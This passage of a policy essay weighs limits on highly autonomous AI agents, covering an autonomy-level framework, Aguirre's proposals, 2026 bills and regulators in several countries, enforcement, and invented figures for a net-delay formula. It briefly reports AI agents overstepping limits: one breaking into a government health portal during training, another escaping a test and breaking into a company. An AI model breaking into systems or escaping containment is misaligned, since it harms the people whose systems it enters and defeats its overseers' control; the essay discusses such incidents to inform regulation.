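Nobody has tried an industry-wide pause, so no one has observed how rivals, investors or chipmakers would behave during one, or how fast work would resume afterwards. The 2023 letter shows only that a request without support from the leading laboratories' heads was not enough to stop them. OpenAI's pauses come closer to a test, but they were too short for much unused hardware to build up. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI may have been catching up, or it may have started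 on the date it had planned all along, or later than planned.

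## What the record suggests for limits on highly autonomous AI agents

The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to stop training stronger models. Other proposals would limit how much an AI system may do without human approval. A highly autonomous AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no such approval. Most of the 2026 bills on the subject followed two incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and in July, another OpenAI system escaped from a test.

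### Levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that nobody should develop the most autonomous agents. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the company that the escaped system broke into the following year. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much control the AI model has over how the surrounding program runs.

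| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which branch of the program to follow | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the functions are for |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
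| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the top level of autonomy, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They want developers not to build such systems, even for private use. They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

To reach this view, they collected product descriptions, industry surveys, research and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. Risks to safety, security and privacy rose with autonomy. For helpfulness and efficiency, both the possible benefits and the risks rose. Their security argument best explains why they set the limit at the top level. At the first four levels, developers choose the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. At the top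 level, an agent can write its own code and may create a breach that nobody foresaw. Their analysis covers arguments and products, and does not measure how much more harm each level causes.

The definition can also be read in two ways. The table assigns the top level to any system that creates and runs new code, so the proposal would ban assistants that programmers use every day, even ones locked inside a secure environment. If the phrase about going beyond constraints is treated as a requirement, those assistants would not count until they escaped. The proposal would then ban little except escapes, which developers already try to prevent.

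### Three abilities in one system

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, uses a different criterion. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he is most worried about systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car has strong autonomy but not strong generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only strong intelligence.

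Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter with each ability a system is strong in. A developer could train a system that was strong in one ability without telling anyone, but might have to show that it was safe before releasing it. If the system was strong in two, the developer would have to register the training and pass independent audits before release. If it was strong in all three, a government would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the developer would also have to guarantee a limit on the risk and build in an off switch that nobody could remove.

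These rules license the dangerous combination of all three abilities instead of banning it, although Aguirre writes of closing the gates to such systems. The only outright ban is on models that use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or more than 10²⁰ per second when running, and it would last until countries agreed to lift it. For systems with all three abilities, Aguirre relies heavily on strict liability, under which developers pay for any harm whether or not they were at fault. Aguirre hopes this will keep companies from building such systems until they can control them.

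The best agents of late 2026 arguably have all three abilities named in the plan, so a rule written for a future technology would now apply to products on sale. When Aguirre wrote, no model had used 10²⁷ operations in training. If training computation has kept growing at the pace of the early 2020s, the largest runs have probably passed that limit.

### Bills and rules in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the broadest American proposal in September 2026. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human cognitive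 performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not mention autonomy, and some existing models may already qualify. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

A bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna comes closer to limiting autonomy itself. It would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The agency would also license model training and deployment. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) bases its description of the bill on a news report of Khanna's summary, so the exact wording may differ.

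Two other American proposals deal with agents' permissions and would leave companies free to develop and sell more capable agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want a federal standards institute to help organisations find the agents on their networks, check who built them and cut off their access, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's draft would create a register of trusted agents and require agents to serve their users' interests, as a trustee must (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

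Australia plans a regulator with binding standards for every leading AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly report any misaligned behaviour, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The laws could begin in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026)). They would not stop development, but a company that refused the conditions could lose the Australian market.

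China has issued several rules and agreements on agents, mostly to make their use safer and more common. A June standard gives agents digital identities, partly to encourage businesses to adopt them, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a voluntary convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, including both stronger security and faster deployment in industry.

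One Chinese rule led companies to withdraw agents. Since 15 July, services that offer lasting emotional companionship have had to detect distress and limit excessive use. The rule exempts AI that helps with work, education or research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents before the rule took effect. Large companies can evidently comply quickly when a strong government sets a deadline, at least if the rule doesn't affect their main business.

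The European Union's AI law came into force in 2024, about three and a half years after it was proposed, which is a long time in AI. Aguirre complains that it restricts only the deployment of very advanced systems in the EU and doesn't prevent anyone from developing them.

### The case against a limit

A limit would sacrifice some benefits, though nobody has measured how much people would lose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomous systems could help people more, for example by guiding a blind person through busy staircases, and that robots could defuse bombs. They see no clear additional benefit in full autonomy. Supporters of AGI disagree and hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but expects that people using less autonomous tools could get almost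 everything else they want from AI.

Requiring human approval can also slow an agent down without making it much safer. An agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour would have to wait for a person at each one, and that person might soon start approving requests without reading them.

Autonomous systems are also hard to identify, because a system's autonomy depends partly on the software around the model and the permissions people give it. In Mitchell and colleagues' example code, a two-line loop is enough to represent a multi-step agent. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous, and suggests training some models to be bad at planning. Regulators therefore have to choose between restricting nearly every strong model, because it could be made into an agent, and restricting the agents people assemble, which may be far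 too numerous to inspect.

Lawler objects that "a pause is not a safeguard", since it neither creates an off switch nor counts the agents already running on a hospital's network. This objection applies to a pause alone, but less to a bill like Khanna's, which would require off switches. Lawler also argues that if America slows down while others speed up, "we get someone else's AI", which is a claim about displacement and entry.

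### Whether developers would comply

Few organisations can train the strongest models, which makes a limit on development easier to enforce. Khanna's agency would concentrate on four companies. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. Aguirre proposes chips that report their location and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. Paul Berg's committee had no such tools in 1974 and relied on biologists' regard for one another.

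But the biologists were not giving up a business. An August 2022 Verfassungsblog article lists conditions that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past, including a long wait for an uncertain reward, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge and public dislike of the technology. According to the article, which appeared before ChatGPT, these conditions were weak or absent in AI. Public concern about AI has grown since then, but so have the potential profits.

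Companies can also stop selling an agent but keep using it themselves. This would be valuable to an AI developer, because its agents can help write the next model. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent entered the Australian government portal during training, not public use. A limit on deployment alone would not have covered it. The breach happened on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. If outsiders can take three months to learn that an agent has entered a government portal, they may never learn about forbidden internal use that harms nobody.

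Employees would be better placed to notice. Some colleagues of Martin Cline and He Jiankui knew or suspected before the public did. Laboratory employees have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which suggests that a company could not count on all its employees to stay silent. Khanna would also put independent auditors inside each leading laboratory, who would report directly to the agency.

### Open-weight models and rivals

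Displacement is easiest through open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power can add the software that turns such a model into an agent and run it in a country without a limit, or secretly in a country with one. The less these models lag behind the best closed ones, the less a limit on the closed ones would achieve.

Downloaded weights are even easier to copy than the smuggled soybeans in Brazil, where a farmer with one bag could grow the next year's seed. A government can't recall the weights, but the strongest models need expensive hardware, which is easier to trace than a bag of seed. Aguirre warns that this advantage will shrink, citing a study in which the cost of hardware for a given performance fell by about 30% a year.

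A limit on development could still slow future open-weight models if it applied to their developers. It might also slow foreign ones if their developers learn partly from the leading American models, because they would have less to copy. The result depends heavily on how much foreign developers rely on those models, which is unclear.

Publicity is a smaller concern with AI agents. They are already well known, and companies advertise what they can do, so potential developers would learn little from another warning. By contrast, officials drew al-Qaeda's attention to a weapon it had apparently overlooked. Detailed accounts of how an agent escaped could help someone misuse agents, but legislators can propose limits without publishing those details.

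New companies are a bigger risk with AI agents than with embryo editing because AI agents already have paying customers. Newcomers to embryo editing had few potential customers, and the ban made investors wary. If a limit bound only some AI developers, the others could take their customers at once. Even a national law that bound all domestic developers equally would favour foreign rivals. Licensing might keep some new companies out, since large companies could more easily afford auditors and the liability insurance that Khanna wants, but that would also leave a dangerous technology in fewer hands.

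### Comparing three designs

A government or industry could try to limit autonomous agents through a voluntary pledge, conditions on public money, or a law. The table compares each with the biotechnology halt it most resembles.

| | Voluntary pledge | Condition on public purchasing or funding | Legislated limit with licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that sign, while they choose to | Government suppliers and grantees | Everyone who develops or sells agents in the country |
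| Likely compliance | Low if it costs much revenue | High where public money matters | High among large companies, if inspectors can see internal use |
| Main way around it | Companies that did not sign | Private customers and investors | Other countries and downloaded models |
| Closest biotechnology case | Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75, which scientists seem to have obeyed | US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–17, which stopped few projects | EU freeze on modified crops, which kept most of them off European farms |
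| Where the likeness fails | Biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months; companies would give up sales, perhaps for years | Virologists lived largely on federal grants; AI companies have plenty of private money | Many European buyers disliked the crops; many businesses want agents |

Several rival Chinese companies signed a July agreement on protecting personal data when using AI agents, in addition to the November convention (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). Neither document commits them to stop building agents, so the two are weak evidence that companies would agree to a halt. American companies considering such an agreement would also have to worry about antitrust law.

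Conditions on public money would reach further if they also covered a recipient's other work. America's 2026 pathogen policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to report risky research funded by others. A government could similarly refuse to buy AI from a company that would not disclose how it used agents internally. However, the company might give up the contract, whereas a virology laboratory usually cannot give up its federal money.

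A legislated limit is the only one of the three that could bind an unwilling company. Its reach would depend on the size of the market it covered. European rules on genetically modified crops influenced farmers in Africa because Europe bought so much of their food. A company might leave Australia rather than redesign its agents, but it would find it very hard to leave a market as large as the United States.

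### Two hypothetical limits

The net-delay formula can be used to compare a limit in one country with a joint limit. In both scenarios, a two-year limit stops the development of agents above an agreed level of autonomy. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | One country alone | Leading producers together |
|---|---|---|
| Length in years (T) | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the world's work covered (s) | 60% | 90% |
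| Compliance (c) | 90% | 80% |
| Displacement (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Entry (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Catch-up in years (k) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Net delay | 0.13 years | 0.75 years |

For one country alone, the arithmetic is:

2 × [0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.10] − 0.1 = 0.132 years, or about seven weeks.

For the leading producers together, it is:

2 × [0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) − 0.05] − 0.3 = 0.752 years, or about nine months.

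The estimate for the joint limit assumes lower compliance, because some governments might sign reluctantly and inspect their own companies leniently. It also assumes more catch-up, because more laboratories would be waiting to resume. The estimated delay is still much longer, mainly because the stopped work could move to fewer places.

Small changes in these assumptions matter most when one country acts alone. If 80% of its stopped work moved elsewhere instead of 60%, the limit would bring the technology forward by about a month (a delay of −0.084 years). The joint limit would still delay the technology by almost four months if compliance fell from 80% to 50%.

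The lag between leaders and followers also limits what the United States could achieve alone. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Chinese open-weight developers were three months behind the leading American companies. If the Americans stopped completely and the Chinese carried on at the pace the Americans would have kept, the Chinese would reach any level of ability three months later than the Americans would have, whether the halt lasted two years or ten. The formula leaves out this limit, so with the numbers for one country it would give a delay of more than a year for a ten-year halt. The limit would be higher if the followers needed to learn from the leaders' models, and lower if a closed Chinese model were less than three months behind.

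A joint limit would avoid that ceiling only if China took part. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each have to decide that the technology was against its own interests, and would then need an agreement with strong verification. Technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders presented the bill, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). But leaders in Beijing presumably also fear falling behind, as Lawler does.

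A rule about what agents are permitted to do should be judged by whether it prevents harm, not by net delay. If an agent needed a hospital's approval before changing patients' records, patients would be safer even if developers built more capable agents just as fast.

### What drafters would have to decide

Anyone drafting a limit should first decide what it is for. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, and most did not explain what benefit the moratorium would bring or how. The proposals on agents could cause the same confusion. Khanna would end the ban when safeguards exist, while Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some control, so they could support the same bill and later disagree about when to repeal it.

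The biotechnology record suggests that a halt should be defined narrowly. Berg's committee kept its list short, and scientists obeyed. The much broader American order of 2025 stopped tuberculosis studies that probably posed little danger. But a definition can also be too narrow, as the 2017 pathogen rules may have been. Khanna's clause about systems that change their own shutdown controls seems a good candidate for a narrow rule, because few users would miss that ability. A ban on every system that matches human performance across many tasks would be much harder to obey.

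The rule should also depend on something that inspectors can observe. The pathogen rules depended on experimental results that nobody could predict. Regulators can measure training computation more easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance with about a sixteenth of the computation after three years, so a fixed cap would soon permit what it was meant to prevent. A rule based on an agent's permissions may last longer. A regulator could ask a company whether its agent can spend money, change its own code or contact outside networks, and then check the answers against the company's logs. Past halts offer little guidance on whether companies would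 keep honest logs.

The conditions for ending a pause also need care. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until a new agency was running and had written its rules. Federal money for IVF research similarly depended on a review board, and it stopped when officials let the board lapse. Setting the pause to expire unless Congress renews it would guard against such neglect, but Congress could keep renewing it, as it has done with its limit on embryo research.

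Finally, people accept a limit more easily if they can get much of what they want another way. Genentech made human insulin with synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover. Aguirre would encourage something similar by exempting developers of weak, narrow or passive systems from strict liability. But someone can turn a passive AI model into an agent by adding a little software, whereas bacteria with a synthetic gene could not turn into the experiment that the rules restricted. Embryo editing is a closer match, because several countries allow it in the laboratory but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Only one team is known to have started such a pregnancy, and it needed willing patients, a clinic and nine months.
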